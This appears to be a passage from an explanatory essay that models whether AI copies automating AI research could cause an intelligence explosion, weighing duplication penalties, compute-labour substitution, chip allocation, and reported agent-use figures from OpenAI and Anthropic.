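In research, λ plays much the same role as k in a joint project. It could be lower for copies than for people, because copies often produce similar ideas. It could also be higher, because copies inside one company can read each other's results, while rival companies keep theirs secret. The penalty applies to researchers working in parallel, so a single researcher who worked 100 times faster would avoid it.

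Forethought's graph of progress after automation leaves out this penalty, which makes the explosion slower but doesn't prevent it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a growth model that includes λ. If experiments don't hold back progress, their model implies that each doubling takes 2^(λ × (1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. With an r of 3, that is 63% as long if λ is 1 and 79% as long if λ is 0.5. Progress accelerates in both cases because estimates of r from past data already reflect duplicated work among human researchers. If copies duplicate each other's work more than people do, r would be lower.

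### Whether labour can replace experiments

Researchers test many of their ideas by training models, which takes chips. If the number of copies grows and the number of chips doesn't, the copies may have more ideas than they can test.

Whitfill and Wu describe how easily labour can replace experiments with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If research compute K and labour L start at 1 and count equally, research effort is

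(0.5 × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + 0.5 × L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of K × L. The table shows how research effort changes when labour grows and research compute stays the same.

| σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (labour can't replace experiments) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |

The penalty for duplication reduces the gain further. If σ is 1 and λ is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in labour raises research effort tenfold but the pace of progress only 3.2-fold.

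If σ is below 1, running more copies can raise research effort only up to a limit. Software could then improve explosively only if each discovery made the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible because it would mean that human researchers alone could cause an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, which measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over those years. If companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, that suggests one can easily replace the other. This method gave an estimate of 2.58, which would make compute and labour good substitutes. They then repeated the analysis using the number of experiments near the scale of each company's largest models instead of raw compute. Such experiments became more expensive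 as the models grew, and the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and none includes a direct figure for research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in the same year give a very different ratio, with only about a tenth of research and development compute going to final training runs.

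The disagreement is largely about how big experiments need to be. Forethought argues that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so copies could run more experiments on the same chips. They could also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Copies could check each experiment for mistakes before it starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. They could also concentrate on prompts and tools, which take little compute to test.

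Whitfill and Wu answer two of these points in their model. If developers use more efficient software to train more capable leading models, experiments near the level of those models still take as large a share of the chips. Human researchers already learn from small experiments, so such experiments ease the limit further only if copies are better at learning from them.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that some improvements help mainly in large training runs. By one estimate, methods for the main phase of training became 2.5 times more efficient each year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. Copies with a fixed set of chips might therefore miss many of the gains that past researchers found as their supply of chips grew. Whitfill and Wu co-wrote the paper, which calls their earlier estimates of σ inconclusive.

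Training a leading model can take months, which is another obstacle that extra copies don't remove. Forethought expects developers to use part of any efficiency gain to shorten training runs. With a 30-fold gain, for example, they could cut a run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. On this view, training time would delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

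### Copies and experiments need the same chips

A chip that is running an AI researcher can't be used for experiments at the same time. If σ is 1 and compute and labour count equally, a developer gets the most research by using half its chips to run copies and half for experiments. If it instead uses 90% to run copies, it has 80% more copies but only a fifth as many experiments, and its research effort falls by 40%.

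OpenAI has recently moved towards running more copies. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, but the growth figure doesn't show whether agents now use 5% of research compute or 50%.

Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its research budget efficiently, a 1% increase in any input raises research effort by 1% multiplied by that input's share of spending. If agents account for 10% of the budget, running 10% more of them raises research effort by about 1%. Knowing how much a company spends on running agents for research would therefore help a lot in estimating the value of extra copies, but they found no public data on this for any company.

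### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. Until June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people had worked. The median researcher by agent usage was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices.

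These numbers are large, but they measure running time rather than useful work. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged whether tasks had succeeded, and the results cover only tasks with a clear outcome. High-level planning still made up a very small share of what agents wrote. OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

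In August, OpenAI researchers who ran experiments were each running more of them than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Agents may have helped, but OpenAI's compute had also grown significantly, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from agents. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up by less than its measures of agent use increase.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The figures come from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which is based on internal records such as Slack messages. Anthropic found no area of research in which Claude worked fully autonomously. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one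 time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls this the clearest indication yet that AI can speed up the development of future models. The index supports a narrower conclusion, because it measures how people and AI divide the work, not how quickly they finish it. A company could use AI for a quarter of its research and release new models no sooner, if the remaining work or the supply of chips limited its progress.

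Some of the remaining work does seem to be slowing Anthropic down. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company said in June 2026 that human code review had become the constraint, as Amdahl's law would predict. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes this kind of limit in its model, where better technology gets more research out of each chip and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Running more copies of the same AI system doesn't reduce that share, so the human tasks limit progress more and more as the number of copies grows.

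### Whether the feedback loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's contribution to research is already large enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score based on many benchmarks.

Past data suggest that algorithms have to become about 15% more efficient to raise the index by one point. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so a 15% gain in efficiency has taken about 15% more research effort. For progress to sustain itself, each new point on the index must therefore increase research effort by at least 15%. If x is that increase, the condition is

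1 × x × 6.5 > 1

Here 1 is the return on research effort (the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort), and 6.5 measures how strongly the index responds to efficiency.

Their rough estimate of x, the productivity gain per point, is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not found a clear benefit from AI in engineering. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which works out to 9% a point over 16 points (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). At 15% a point, they would be more than nine times as productive.

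Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point. Even these are the workers' own estimates, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of a risk report by Anthropic, warns that such surveys seldom give well-calibrated answers.

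The 15% threshold is also uncertain. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite is tenfold. If that is right and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. An average over 16 points would also hide any recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that each point now adds more to research than it used to. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that progress was not yet sustaining itself, and it provides little evidence about the next generation of models.

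Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be short. Agents are most useful on tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making a program run faster on a chip. A program that already runs at half of the chip's maximum speed can only get twice as fast, and after that further gains have to come from research that agents may do less well.

### Many agents and a modest speed-up

Many agents can do excellent work and still speed up research only a little. Suppose each of OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday were as productive as the human one. Total research labour would be 4.1 times what people provide alone, but if λ is 0.5, the pace of progress would only double. If experiments also limit research, with σ at 1 and compute and labour counting equally, the pace would rise by about 40%.

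We therefore can't conclude from a modest speed-up that copies are poor researchers, or from the use of 30,000 agents that an explosion is near. What happens next depends on the cause of the gap between the number of agents and the speed-up. If agents achieve less per hour than people because they need frequent correction, a better model could close much of the gap within months. If they mostly duplicate each other's work, a developer would have to give them more varied tasks or run fewer of them at higher speed. If they are waiting for experiments, more copies would help little until the developer bought more chips.

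Experiments inside the companies could separate these causes, which counting agents can't do. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, and using AI labour instead of human labour to save money. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be open to the same doubts as other survey answers.

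Companies would also have to watch for research speeding up substantially before AI can do all of it. METR criticises Anthropic's risk report for overlooking this possibility. In the formulas above, labour can grow a great deal while people still do some of the work, as long as their part doesn't delay the rest.
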